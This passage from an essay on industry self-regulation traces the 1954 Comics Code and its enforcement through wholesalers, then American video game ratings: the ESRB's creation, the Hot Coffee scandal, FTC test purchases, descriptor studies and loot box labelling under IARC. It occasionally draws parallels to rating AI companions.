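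The senators also questioned the independence of the Child Study Association, which advised parents on comics. National Comics, the publisher of Superman, had given the association money and employed one of its staff as a consultant. In its report, the subcommittee accepted that publishers could hire experts, but said the association should disclose such ties whenever it assessed comics. Ash defends the association on the grounds that neither side had hidden the arrangement and that National was not one of the publishers under attack.

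### What the publishers banned

A few weeks after the hearings, Gaines called a meeting of publishers. *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* reports that he wanted a new association to head off legislation, handle public relations and work with psychologists to study whether comics caused delinquency. The nine publishers who came first voted to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, and Gaines walked out.

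In September the other publishers announced the Comics Magazine Association of America, with John Goldwater, co-publisher of Archie Comics, as president. They wanted a public figure in charge, as the film industry and baseball had, and hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, to run their code. Murphy took the job on condition that members cancel their horror comics, and they dropped thirty-five titles before the new rules took effect.

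The association adopted the Comics Code on October 26, 1954. Its 41 provisions, reproduced in History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, barred the words "horror" and "terror" from titles and prohibited scenes involving "walking dead, torture, vampires and vampirism, ghouls, cannibalism, and werewolfism". A publisher could not keep a vampire story by making it less bloody, so the rules removed most of the horror genre, including stories that might not have frightened anyone.

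Crime comics could continue in a tamer form. The word "crime" could not appear alone on a cover, stories could not encourage disrespect for the police, and "in every instance good shall triumph over evil". In EC's "Orphan", one of the stories in the Senate report, a girl shoots her drunken father and frames her mother, who goes to the electric chair with her lover. The girl then happily moves in with her aunt. To satisfy the rule that good must triumph, EC would have had to punish the girl, which would have spoiled the twist the story depended on.

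Other rules went beyond crime and horror. Stories could not make divorce look desirable, and writers had to use good grammar "wherever possible". A general clause banned anything contrary to the "spirit and intent" of the Code, which let Murphy reject work that broke no specific rule. Amy Kiste Nyberg, who wrote a history of the Code, says comics received the seal only if they suited the youngest readers. Like the film Code, the Comics Code had no category for adults.

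### From the drawing to the newsstand

Publishers submitted the original artwork before printing. Murphy and five reviewers checked each page and suggested changes. They stamped and microfilmed the pages they approved, then compared them with the published comic some months later. A publisher who restored a cut panel after approval therefore risked being caught.

By late December 1954 the office had reviewed 400 issues, rejected 126 stories and required changes to 5,656 drawings. *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) quotes Murphy as saying that a quarter of the changes were meant "to de-emphasize feminine curves". Publishers had set up the office mainly in response to complaints about murder and horror, but women's figures had evidently become a large part of its work.

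Approved comics carried a seal shaped like a postage stamp, and the first fully sealed issues were dated March 1955. The association could not compel other publishers to submit their comics, but wholesalers could, by refusing to handle most comics without the seal. Nyberg calls the wholesalers the Code's enforcement arm.

Wholesalers could ruin a publisher by refusing its comics. Printers shipped comics directly to local wholesalers, who made up mixed bundles of magazines for roughly 100,000 newsdealers. Publishers usually printed at least 300,000 copies of an issue, and the average publisher needed to sell about 65% of them to break even. If the wholesalers who normally took more than about 35% of the copies sent them back, the issue would lose money even if every other copy sold.

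Newsdealers had less power to refuse comics than their suppliers did. Some testified that if they turned down crime and horror comics, wholesalers withheld the popular magazines they needed, though distributors denied this. Dealers could return unsold copies, but a small shop that stocked hundreds of titles could not easily inspect each one when it arrived. The seal mattered most further up the supply chain, where a single refusal could keep a comic out of every shop in a town.

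The reviewers also made mistakes. At a hearing in New York in February 1955, Wertham displayed a bullwhip and a throwing knife that he had ordered through an advertisement in an approved comic. The Code prohibited advertisements for knives, but children could buy the weapons from a catalogue advertised in 47 comics. Murphy's staff had approved the catalogue's advertisements without discovering what it sold. Murphy called this an oversight and cancelled the advertisements.

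### What the subcommittee wanted

The Senate subcommittee published its report on March 14, 1955. The subcommittee rejected all government censorship of comics as incompatible with a free press, but it also rejected the argument that an industry could publish what it liked until someone proved harm beyond a reasonable doubt. It said publishers should remove anything that might harm children, even though experts disagreed about the evidence.

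The report assigned primary responsibility for content to publishers and a major share to the thirteen national distributors, who often advanced publishers money. It said that using some 1,350 wholesale businesses as censors would be "highly impractical and wasteful". That would have been true if wholesalers had needed to judge the stories themselves, but with a seal they could leave the judging to Murphy's office and check the cover.

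The subcommittee, which Kefauver chaired by the time of its report, also listed what a successful scheme required: clear rules, public education, buyers who looked for the seal, and trained staff who could act independently. It called the new Code a step in the right direction, but warned that "other ways and means" would follow if the Code failed.

### Why Dell could stay out

By December 1954, 28 of 31 publishers had joined the association. The exceptions were Dell, EC and Gilberton, the publisher of *Classics Illustrated*. Wholesalers continued to carry Dell's comics and *Classics Illustrated* without the seal, but refused EC's.

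Dell sold 435 million comics in 1953, or about 36 million a month, which was more than a third of the market even on the highest estimates of total sales. EC guaranteed its advertisers sales of 1.5 million a month, about 2% of the subcommittee's estimate for the industry. A wholesaler could therefore drop EC with little loss and avoid angry parents, but dropping Dell would have meant losing a large part of the comics business.

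Reputation probably mattered as well. Dell had never published crime or horror comics, and Gilberton insisted that its educational titles were not comic books. Still, Dell's publisher, George Delacorte, complained that the missing seal led people to suggest that Dell comics were bad, so in March 1955 the company began printing its own "Pledge to Parents".

Comics without the seal were, on average, more wholesome than those with it. In 1956, a volunteer committee in Cincinnati that reviewed comics for parents objected to something in 105 of 203 comics with the seal, but in only 10 of 65 without it. The committee used its own standards, and the comics without the seal presumably included many Dell titles. Even so, a parent who assumed that the seal marked the safer comics would often have been wrong, much as Meyer had predicted.

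### Did rivals use the Code against EC?

Gaines had some reason to be suspicious. His competitors ran the association, its president published Archie's teenage comedies, and the nine publishers' first vote would have eliminated EC's best-selling titles. Gaines estimated that about 500 comics were competing for newsstand space, so the surviving publishers stood to gain whenever a title was cancelled.

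The order of events weakens the theory that rivals designed the Code to destroy EC. Wholesalers were already refusing Gaines's comics when he called the publishers together, and he announced the end of his horror and crime titles six weeks before the Code's adoption. Independent News, a distributor with the same owners as National Comics, was removing comics from its own list before there was a code to enforce. Its circulation director said in the *Testimony of Harold Chamberlain* that it had dropped several weird and horror titles in response to the April hearings.

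The final Code was also milder than the first vote, since it allowed "crime" in titles. EC was a small competitor, and Ash cites the historian Jean-Paul Gabilliet, who argues that it never threatened the dominance of funny-animal and teen comics. A more obvious reason for the larger publishers to act against EC was that Gaines's comics and testimony were damaging the whole industry's reputation.

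Gaines first tried a "clean, clean line" of comics without joining the association. Distributors refused it, so he joined around the end of 1954. *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* describes his comics as untouchable even with the seal, which suggests that EC's reputation put off wholesalers as much as the missing seal had. He fought with Murphy for ten months and resigned on October 25, 1955. He then gave up comic books and concentrated on *Mad*, which he had turned into a magazine and which the Code did not cover.

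Other publishers besides EC suffered. Ace Magazines and Lev Gleason Publications, both known for crime comics, had closed by the end of 1956, and several smaller firms closed in 1958. Ash writes that National and Marvel carried on much as before because they already had strict rules of their own. Marvel had published horror too, and one of the stories in the Senate report appeared under its Atlas name, but the company had other comics to sell. The Code therefore favoured large publishers with varied or inoffensive lists, whether or not anyone intended this.

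### Other reasons for the slump

The trade magazine *Printers' Ink* estimated that comics sales fell from a high of 90 million a month in 1953 to about 50 million in July 1955 and 40 million by the end of that year. It attributed the fall to the campaign against horror comics and said that the more respectable titles were selling well. The size of the fall is uncertain because few publishers reported audited figures. The Senate subcommittee's deliberately cautious estimate for 1953 was 68 million a month.

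The decline had also begun before the Code. The number of comics published each year peaked in 1952, according to Ash. Nyberg adds that television was taking readers away and that publishers had trouble with distribution. Neither measures how many sales comics lost to television, so its effect is hard to separate from the Code's. New York and other states also restricted sales of some comics in 1955, which may have made shops more cautious.

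American News, one of the biggest distributors, collapsed in 1957. That may have contributed to the closures of 1958 but cannot explain those of 1955 and 1956. The Code and the campaign that produced it are the most likely causes of the loss of horror comics, since Murphy and the distributors removed those titles directly. It is less certain that the Code and the campaign caused the overall fall in comics sales.

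### The "Judgment Day" dispute

The best-known dispute between Gaines and Murphy was over "Judgment Day", an EC science-fiction story in which an astronaut visits a planet where robots practise segregation. The final panel reveals that he is black and shows beads of sweat on his face.

Nyberg sets out three conflicting accounts. In the first, Gaines said Murphy's office rejected the story under the rule against ridiculing a race or religion, but backed down when he threatened to sue. In the second, Gaines failed to get approval and printed the comic with the seal anyway. In the third, his business manager said Murphy objected to the robots because he believed on religious grounds that only humans could think.

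The rule prohibited "ridicule or attack on any religious or racial group". If Gaines's account is right, Murphy's office used it against a story that opposed racism, a misreading like Wertham's of "The Whipping". If the business manager's account is right, no specific rule applied, and Murphy would have had to rely on the general clause about the spirit of the Code. In all three versions, the office first refused the story, but they differ on why and on whether it ever approved the comic. A published decision with reasons would have settled both points.

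### How the Code lost its hold

Marvel was more cooperative than the usual story of the Code's decline suggests, according to the association's files, which Nyberg used. In that story, Marvel defied the censors in 1971 with three *Spider-Man* issues about drug abuse. The files show that Marvel asked for permission and the association refused, but the request prompted it to review its rules. Publishers agreed on revisions in December 1970 and brought them into force on February 1, 1971. On the same day, they held a special meeting to reprimand Marvel, whose representative promised that it would publish nothing else without the seal. The three issues came out without the seal, with cover dates from May to July.

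The 1971 Code loosened the rules on crime and sex, lifted the general ban on horror comics and added a section on drugs. It still treated comics as a medium for children. By the late 1970s only Archie, Marvel, Harvey and DC, the successor to National, remained active in the association.

A new way of selling comics weakened the Code more than *Spider-Man* did. Specialist distributors began taking orders from comics shops and supplying them directly, and neither the distributors nor the shops insisted on the seal. New publishers could sell stories for adults without going through the general magazine wholesalers. The Code had lost its enforcers, much as the film Code had when the studios sold their theatres. Even members of the association created separate lines for the specialist shops to avoid review.

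DC then used the threat of leaving to get looser rules. In the 1980s it called the 1971 Code an embarrassment and considered dropping the seal, while Archie wanted to keep the old rules. In 1989 the association compromised by adopting general principles, with separate, more specific guidelines for editors. It kept the guidelines confidential, so parents who saw the seal could no longer find out exactly what the Code prohibited.

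Marvel left the Code in 2001 and began rating its own comics, with categories similar to those for films. It could publish for different ages, but no outside body checked its ratings before the comics went on sale. By 2011 only DC and Archie still used the Code's seal, which had shrunk to a tiny mark on the cover. DC announced that January that it would stop using it, and Archie soon followed. The association dissolved and donated the rights to the seal to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, which pays to defend comics creators and shops against censorship.

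## Video game ratings in the United States

American game companies adopted industry-wide age ratings in 1994, while a bill in Congress proposed that the government set up a rating system instead. Their rating board, the ESRB, still runs the scheme, gives parents more detail than the film board does, and can fine companies that hide content. But its raters mostly see what the publisher chooses to show them.

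### Nintendo's rules and Sega's ratings

In 1993 the console makers Nintendo and Sega controlled about 90% of the American market, by one senator's estimate. They handled violence in opposite ways.

Nintendo effectively had an approval code. It refused games with excessive violence, sexual content or illegal drugs, and a security chip in its consoles and games let it impose these rules on about seventy outside companies. One of them, Acclaim, published *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which the winner could rip out the loser's heart. Nintendo made Acclaim remove the blood and the killings from the Nintendo version.

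Sega allowed violent content in games and relied on age ratings, with three categories: GA for general audiences, MA-13 and MA-17. Outside experts in fields such as psychology and education assigned the ratings and gave *Mortal Kombat* an MA-13.

Sega wanted other companies to use its system, but Nintendo refused. *The Ratings Game, Part 3*, from the Digital Antiquarian's history of computer games, quotes Arthur Pober, the psychologist who chaired Sega's council. Pober said that Howard Lincoln, who effectively ran Nintendo of America with its founder, would not join any group Sega had created. Lincoln gave the Senate a more principled objection, that ratings would not make games less violent and might lead to an "open season" on more violent ones.

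Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl held their first hearing on December 9, 1993. The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (2021) reproduces an edited transcript. Lieberman showed clips from *Mortal Kombat* and from *Night Trap*, a Sega game with filmed actors in which the player tries to save young women from hooded attackers. Sega's representative, Bill White, said that *Night Trap* was for adults and carried an MA-17 rating. Howard Lincoln of Nintendo replied that the game had no rating when it first went on sale, and that a child could still buy it in a toy shop.

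Perrin Kaplan, a former Nintendo executive, told Vice (2016) that Nintendo leaked *Night Trap* to some journalists before the hearing to draw attention away from itself. *Wicked Games, Part 2* calls the crisis largely a "self-inflicted wound" caused by Nintendo and Sega's competition for older players. That is plausible, but violent crime was also unusually high in 1993, and politicians were looking for causes.

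On the morning of the hearing, a coalition of game companies and retailers announced that it would develop a common rating system. Lieberman called this the least the industry could do. He asked who would assign the ratings, whether every company would take part and whether shops would face penalties for selling to children. He also worried that companies would use strict ratings to attract children, and cited a magazine advertisement boasting that *Splatterhouse 3* was just the kind of game that rating systems were for. Kohl ended his questions to the two companies by warning, "if you don't do something about it, we will".

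### The bill and the new board

Lieberman introduced the Video Game Rating Act on February 3, 1994. Under the bill, the president would have appointed a temporary five-member commission to set up a permanent government rating body. Lieberman and his allies said they would drop the bill if the industry produced an acceptable rating system of its own.

At a trade show in January, the Software Publishers Association, which mainly represented makers of computer software, called a meeting that descended into shouting. Some companies wanted to dare the senators to pass a law, since a court might well strike it down. Jack Heistand of the publisher Electronic Arts then arranged a separate meeting of five console makers and two publishers. On March 4 he told a second hearing that all new games released after October would carry ratings, and Kohl praised the industry's progress.

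In April, the companies formed a trade association, now called the Entertainment Software Association, and gave it the task of creating the ESRB. Hollywood's trade association offered to rate games. In *Part 3* of an oral history commissioned by the ESRB, Harris (2019) quotes Heistand's objection that the film studios ran that association and competed with games for people's time. The companies also rejected Sega's ratings, which Nintendo would never have accepted, but they hired Pober to design the replacement.

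Computer-game publishers did not want a body controlled by makers of competing machines to rate their products, so they created the Recreational Software Advisory Council. It asked publishers to fill in a questionnaire, then rated violence, sex and language on a scale from zero to four, with no age categories. *Doom*, a game about shooting demons, scored only three for violence because the monsters attacked first, so the killing was not "gratuitous".

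The senators preferred the ESRB. At a third hearing, on July 29, Lieberman said they would drop their bill once the new ratings were in use, Supermarket News reported. The ESRB opened on September 16. In *Part 4* of the same history (Harris, 2020), Don James of Nintendo recalled that the government never formally called off the threat, but that it gradually faded.

Lincoln's prediction about violence soon came true at his own company. In September 1994 Nintendo allowed *Mortal Kombat II* on its console with all its gore, under a temporary label marking it unsuitable for anyone under seventeen. Ratings let Nintendo abandon part of its approval code, much as they had let film studios abandon their own code.

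### How a boxed game gets its rating

The publisher fills in a detailed questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling, drugs and matters such as how much control the player has. It also makes a video of typical play that must include the game's most extreme content. ESRB's *Ratings Process* says the publisher must also disclose relevant material on the disc even if players cannot reach it. The board adopted that requirement in 2005, after the scandal over *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*.

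At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend an age category, descriptors and interactive elements. The ESRB's staff then compare the result with earlier ratings of similar games. The publisher can accept the rating, change the game and resubmit it, or appeal to a panel of publishers, retailers and other professionals.

The raters are adults with no ties to the games industry, and the board keeps their names secret. In 2006 they worked part-time in New York, with at most one session a week of two or three hours. Game Developer's *This Game Is Not Yet Rated* describes a group of six who could rate 150 games a month before the holidays. With three raters for every game, each would have had to judge about 75 games a month, which they could hardly have done without relying on edited footage.

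The main age categories are E for everyone, E10+ for ages ten and older, T for ages thirteen and older, M for ages seventeen and older, and AO for adults only. Of the 1,133 ratings the board issued in 2005, 12% were M, according to *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance* (Vance, 2006), given to a House subcommittee.

The ESRB has more than thirty descriptors, such as "Blood and Gore" and "Use of Drugs", up from seventeen in 1994. In 2008 it began publishing longer summaries of boxed games on its website. In 2013 it added notices about interactive elements, such as in-game purchases. Games sold only as downloads get their ratings automatically from a questionnaire instead.

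After release, testers play some games to check the publisher's description of the content. Under an enforcement system dating from 2000, a publisher that concealed content may have to withdraw advertisements, put new stickers on boxes or recall the game. The ESRB can also fine it up to $1 million in the worst cases, or stop rating its games.

### Why console makers and shops mattered more than fines

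The threat to stop rating a company's games is serious only because other businesses insist on ratings. A company needs a console maker's licence to publish on its console, so console makers could require ratings as a condition of sale. Sony required them when it entered the market with the PlayStation. Riley Russell, who worked there at the time, told Harris that Sony wanted more adult games on its console while still reassuring families. This gave Sony a commercial reason to enforce ratings.

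Anyone could write and sell a computer game without a licence. In the five years when the two rating bodies competed, some computer games carried the ESRB's symbols, some carried the other council's and many carried none. The same publishers often made games for both markets, so the console licence probably explains most of the difference in labelling between console and computer games.

Large retailers provided another check. Most would not stock unrated games, and some also refused games rated AO, according to *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc., and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's consumer protection agency. An AO rating therefore shut a publisher out of much of its market, even though the minimum age for AO was only a year higher than for M.

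### The hidden scene in *San Andreas*

*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* is a crime game made by Rockstar Games and published by its parent company, Take-Two. In September 2004 the companies submitted it to the ESRB, which gave it an M rating and descriptors including "Strong Sexual Content". It went on sale for the PlayStation 2 in October and became the best-selling game of the year.

The companies had not told the board about an unfinished minigame in which the player controls the main character during sex. Developers had cut it from normal play but left the code on the disc, along with unused images of nude women. According to the FTC, the ESRB's published rules at the time covered content players could unlock with cheat codes, but not content they could reach only by altering the software. The companies could therefore have answered the board's published questions accurately without mentioning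 the scene.

The PC version came out on June 7, 2005. Two days later, an outside programmer posted a small program called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked the scene, and an updated version on June 11 made the women nude. Within weeks, PlayStation 2 and Xbox owners could also reach the scene by modifying their consoles or installing special software. The files had been on sale for about eight months when Hot Coffee appeared, and testers who only played the game would not have found them.

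On July 20 the ESRB revoked the rating, and the companies agreed not to contest an AO rating with an added descriptor for nudity. Walmart, Target and Best Buy said that day that they would remove every copy, and Circuit City followed the next day (Associated Press, 2005). The companies had to relabel or recall their stock and offer a patch that disabled Hot Coffee. In September they released a new version without the scene, again rated M.

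Parents saw the age on the label rise from seventeen to eighteen and the word "nudity" added. The label had already warned of strong sexual content. Take-Two put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million, according to the FTC. After the scandal, the board reviewed its enforcement system and then introduced a maximum fine of $1 million, less than a twentieth of that cost.

The FTC accused the companies of deceptive advertising, arguing that they had promoted the game as M-rated without disclosing that the discs contained unrated material that could change the rating. The case did not depend on whether the companies had broken the ESRB's rules. Once a company uses a voluntary rating to sell a product, consumer protection law can apply to what the rating leads buyers to believe.

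The settlement the FTC announced in June 2006 was mild. The companies had to disclose, on their packaging and in advertisements, content relevant to a game's rating, unless they had already disclosed it sufficiently to the rating body. They also had to set up a system for reviewing everything in a game before submitting it. They paid no fine, but risked up to $11,000 for each later violation of the order, which could last twenty years. The Washington Times (2006) reported that lawmakers criticised the agency for taking nearly a year to produce such a limited result.

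Vance told Congress that no rating system could have found the scene before release. A board probably could not have found it by watching videos, or even by playing every game. But this is a weaker defence of the system, because the companies had cut the scene themselves and could have reported it if asked on the form. The FTC's order sensibly made them responsible for searching their own products.

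A better form would not solve the whole problem, because publishers may not answer it fully. In 2006 the ESRB raised the rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a fantasy game, from T to M. The game's discs also contained undisclosed locked content, but Vance said the main reason was that the blood and gore were more extreme than the co-publisher had shown the board. The board had asked about blood and received an incomplete answer.

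A board that rates software from its maker's description is open to both failures. If a form for AI companions asked only what the character says, a company could truthfully omit a feature it had built but not yet switched on. If the form also asked about such features, someone would still need enough access to check the answers. An outsider could find the hidden scene because every buyer had the game's complete files, but users of a companion usually cannot see its instructions or memory rules.

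### Sending teenagers into shops

After the Columbine shooting in 1999, President Clinton asked the FTC to study how companies marketed violent entertainment to children. The FTC's first report, in September 2000, found that film, music and game companies routinely aimed advertising at children under 17 for products the companies themselves had labelled as unsuitable or needing parental caution. The test purchases at theatres that began that year were part of the same project, which also covered shops.

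The FTC's contractors sent children aged 13 to 16, without a parent, to try to buy M-rated games, tickets to R-rated films and music with a Parental Advisory label, which warns of explicit content. Later rounds added DVDs. The 2003 round covered 899 theatres and shops in 39 states.

Game shops enforced the ratings poorly at first. In 2000, 85% of the children who tried to buy an M-rated game succeeded. The share fell to 78% in 2001, 69% in 2003 and 42% in a survey that began in late 2005, according to the FTC. Over the same period, the share of clerks who asked the child's age rose from 15% to 50%.

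The last three rounds tested all the products. The table gives the share of children who managed to buy each one. The figures come from the FTC, which released the results of the last round in 2013.

| Product | 2009 | November 2010 to January 2011 | April to June 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVDs | 54% | 38% | 30% |
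| Unrated DVDs of films rated R in theatres | 58% | 47% | 30% |
| CDs with a Parental Advisory label | 72% | 64% | 47% |

Enforcement clearly improved, but the surveys don't show why. GameSpot's *ESRB outlines Commitment to Parents* reported that in June 2006 chains with about 80% of the American game market promised not to sell M or AO games to children, but the share of successful purchases had already fallen sharply by then. The FTC's publication of the results could also have influenced shops, as could several states' attempts to ban such sales, which continued until the Supreme Court rejected California's ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* in 2011.

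In the round that began in 2005, children succeeded in 35% of attempts at national chains but 63% at local and regional sellers. The 2012 round covered only national and regional chains, so its 13% success rate is weak evidence about small independent shops. It is still a large improvement on the earlier 35% at national chains.

A chain could also enforce one label well and another poorly. In 2012 Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy M-rated games, but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of the children who tried to buy them. Since both labels set the limit at seventeen, the difference probably came from Target's procedures. Stores enforced the music label least, perhaps partly because it warned of explicit content without giving an age for clerks to check.

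These tests measured whether a clerk would sell a physical product or a ticket to an unaccompanied child. They did not cover downloads, phone games or online shops. Associated Press (2009) reported that the FTC ranked game companies above film and music companies at protecting children, but wanted all three to do better on newer technologies such as mobile games and viral online marketing.

The tests also missed children who played a sibling's copy or got an adult to buy the game. Vance cited an FTC finding that adults took part in 83% of game purchases. The test purchases don't show whether an adult who bought an M-rated game had read the label and decided that the game suited the child, or hadn't looked at the label.

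ESRB's *Ratings* still tells parents that shops turn away 87% of children who try to buy M-rated games. The page does not mention that the figure comes from test purchases of boxed games in 2012.

### What the descriptors left out

Even if every shop enforced the age categories, the descriptors could still give parents an incomplete picture. Kevin Haninger and Kimberly Thompson of the Harvard School of Public Health tested the descriptors in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (2004), published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They listed all 396 T-rated games released for the main American consoles by April 2001 and drew a random sample of 81. They played each game for at least an hour, recorded what they saw and compared it with the descriptors on the box.

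The violence descriptors were reliable. The researchers saw intentional violence in 79 games, and their observations matched the board's descriptors in 77. The descriptors often omitted other content. Of the 22 games with sexual themes, 16 had a matching descriptor, as did 14 of the 22 with profanity. Only one of the 12 games that showed alcohol, tobacco or other drugs had a matching descriptor. Altogether, 39 games (48%) lacked a descriptor for content that the researchers thought could warrant one.

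Some press coverage made the results look much worse. Tanner reported in *Video Game Ratings Under Scrutiny* that only 20% of the games with sexual content disclosed it on the label. The 16 games that disclosed it were 20% of the whole sample, but 73% of the games with sexual content.

An hour is also a small part of many games, so the researchers could have missed content. In seven games, they did not see something listed in a descriptor. Longer play might have confirmed those descriptors, but it might also have revealed more unlabelled content, so the 48% could be too low by the researchers' own standard.

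The ESRB replied that the researchers' judgments were subjective and no more valid than those of its trained raters. It also pointed to research showing that parents agreed with its ratings. In one survey it commissioned, 401 parents watched footage from 80 games and agreed with the ratings 83% of the time (Game Developer, 2004). This is a reasonable defence of the age categories, but Haninger and Thompson asked whether the descriptors omitted content. A parent could agree that a game suited teenagers and still want to know that its characters drank alcohol.

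In 2006 the Harvard team published a similar study of M-rated games, which found unlabelled content in 81% of its sample, according to HealthDay's *Video Games Labels May Omit Some Violent Content*. The board gave a stronger answer this time. In *Statement by ESRB President Patricia E. Vance*, Vance (2006) replied that descriptors were never meant to list everything in a game. Raters choose them with the age category in mind, to explain the rating or to flag what would most concern a parent. She also objected to the researchers' definitions, noting in her testimony that an earlier study had classed 62% of play in *Pac-Man* as violent.

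Vance's explanation means that game descriptors, like the film board's, can leave out content that is mild for the category. She told Congress that an M-rated game in which a character smokes might not get a tobacco descriptor, because its violence, sex and language would matter more. She was right that many parents would not consider *Pac-Man* violent, and that a box listing every minor incident would be hard to use.

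## Rating game features: loot boxes, daily rewards and open chat

A game with no blood, sex or swearing can still push a child to spend money, come back every day or talk to strangers. Rating boards built their age categories around what a game depicts, so they had to decide whether such features should count. In 2026 the European board let these features raise a game's age rating, and the American board refused. This case is the closest in this history to AI companions.

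### How loot boxes got a label but no age

A loot box is an in-game purchase with contents that are at least partly random. Players pay with money, or with a game currency bought with money, before they find out what they got. They might get a pack of footballers or, in "gacha" games, a new character to play. Critics worry that loot boxes resemble gambling and lead children to overspend.

On April 13, 2020, the ESRB and PEGI announced a warning label for loot boxes with the words "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". PEGI (Pan-European Game Information) is the industry's rating system for most of Europe, with categories for ages 3, 7, 12, 16 and 18. Both boards avoided the term "loot boxes" because they thought it might confuse parents who knew little about games. Some American lawmakers wanted a blunter warning. One bill, which did not pass, would have required a bright red warning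 about "gambling-like mechanisms which may be harmful or addictive".

The loot box label had no effect on a game's age category, because neither board regarded loot boxes as gambling. Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, notes that a game could carry the label and still be rated for the youngest children. Yet from 2020 PEGI rated every new game with simulated gambling 18. A pretend slot machine made a new game adults-only, while a child could spend real money on random footballers in a game rated 3. These ratings are consistent only if they cover a game's content but not its purchases.

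### One questionnaire for many countries

Most games now get their ratings without anyone at a rating board looking at them first. Developers fill in a single questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which the ESRB, PEGI and boards in other countries run together. IARC's software applies each board's rules to the developer's answers, so a game's rating can differ between countries. The strategy game *Guns of Glory*, for example, was rated Everyone 10+ in the American Google Play store and PEGI 7 in the Danish one. But notices about features, including the one for random items, are meant to be the same everywhere.

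The boards adopted this system because there are so many games. PEGI's examiners in Britain and the Netherlands still play console games before issuing a rating. But PEGI used to issue about 1,500 licences a year and now issues that many a day, according to *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026), notes published by the European Union programme Better Internet for Kids. In 2006, the ESRB's six raters could handle 150 games a month, so one day's games would have taken them ten months. PEGI (2026) puts the number of games in phone app stores at several hundred thousand, many of them continually updated. Platforms where users publish their own games have several million.

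Checking therefore happens after release. The boards say they monitor ratings and that stores correct errors promptly, and Google warns developers that false answers may get an app suspended or removed. But IARC told Xiao that its monitors compare a game only with the rules in force when the developer submitted it. Public complaints had not helped much either, as the ESRB said in early 2023 that it had never received one about an inaccurate label.

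Some large stores are outside the system. Apple uses its own questionnaire, and Steam, the main shop for computer games, lets publishers choose whether to show a PEGI rating. PEGI said at the June meeting that some developers were moving to Steam because it had fewer rules.

### How often the label was missing

Leon Xiao, who researches video game law, checked whether games with loot boxes carried the label. He began with games that the ESRB and PEGI had rated themselves. By September 2022, both boards had rated 66 games that at least one of them had labelled. Only one board had applied the label to 40 of these games (60.6%).

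Most of these gaps involved games rated before the label existed. PEGI had invited publishers to add it to older games, but the ESRB had not, so *FIFA 15* to *FIFA 20* carried the label in Europe but not in America. After excluding such games and a few special cases, Xiao concluded that the ESRB had wrongly omitted the label from four of the remaining 31 games and PEGI from one, a total of 16.1%.

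One of the ESRB's errors was to leave the random-items label off *Genshin Impact*, one of the most popular games in the world, for more than two years. Players pay for random draws to obtain new characters, and the draws are central to the game. The publisher did not tell the ESRB about them, and the raters did not notice. The ESRB told Xiao that its testing after release "largely focused" on material that could affect an age rating or a content descriptor. It classed the random-items label as an interactive element, which is neither. Keeping loot boxes out of the age rating therefore made testers less likely to look for them.

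The results for self-declared ratings were much worse. In January 2023 Xiao randomly sampled 100 Google Play games that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. Only 29 had the label. He played each of the other 71 for up to an hour, and all of them still sold loot boxes. Thirteen of the 100 were simulated casino games, which some researchers would not count, but without them 69% would still have lacked the label. The sample came from lists of high-earning games, so lower-earning games may have done better or worse.

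IARC replied that the label had reached Google Play only in February 2022 and that games rated earlier did not need it. If so, many of the 71 developers had not lied on the form, because their version had not asked about loot boxes. The effect on parents was the same, since nothing in the store explained that older games were exempt. *Beneath the label* argues convincingly that IARC could have required new answers with each software update, and every game in the sample had been updated since February 2022. Xiao also quickly found 11 unlabelled games released after that date. IARC said that developers had submitted many of these before the label was introduced, but outsiders could not check this because submission dates are not public.

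The exemption favoured established companies. A new game had to disclose its loot boxes, while an older rival with millions of players could keep selling them without a label.

Xiao sent IARC a list of 84 unlabelled games, including 13 he had found outside his main sample. IARC agreed to label 79 of them and decided that the other five did not need a label, but it corrected only the exact listings he had reported. *Castle Clash* had 15 store entries for different versions, and after IARC labelled the English one, the rest stayed unlabelled despite having more than 35 million downloads between them. Even correct labels were hard to find, because users had to tap a small icon or open a second page to see them.

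IARC also refused to label *Roblox*, a platform where users publish games for one another, saying it was not rated as a game. Xiao objected that Google listed it under games, and that Roblox had required creators to publish the odds of their random items since 2019, so the company knew the items existed. In September 2022, PEGI had replaced the platform's 7 rating with a general "Parental Guidance" notice because its contents varied so much. The notice was honest but gave parents almost no information. By June 2026, Roblox was about to adopt IARC, so that individual games on it would get their own ratings. A companion platform with millions of user-made characters would face the same choice between one vague label and a self-declared label for each character.

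### Did compliance improve?

Rating boards appear to label loot boxes reliably in the games they review themselves. In *Is loot box presence in video games being correctly and consistently labelled?*, Xiao (2024) compared the 2023 decisions of the ESRB, PEGI and Germany's separate board, the USK. The ESRB and PEGI had labelled every game with loot boxes that they rated that year, and the USK seemed to have missed two. Because the study found missing labels by comparing the boards' decisions, it would not detect a game that all three had overlooked.

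Human reviewers may deserve only part of the credit. PEGI told Xiao that its examiners often cannot see loot boxes, because the copy they play before release is not connected to the game's online shop, so they too depend heavily on the publisher's answers. Their task is also smaller, since only 2% to 3% of the console and computer games PEGI rates have loot boxes. A publisher that hides content from either board also risks a large fine, up to €500,000 in PEGI's case.

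Phone games showed no such improvement in the United Kingdom. In 2022 the government chose to let the industry regulate loot boxes itself before considering a law. Ukie, the games trade body, published 11 principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to follow them. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games before and after the deadline. Of the games with loot boxes, 23.5% disclosed them on their App Store page, 8.6% gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found, and none asked for a parent's consent before letting a player under 18 buy one.

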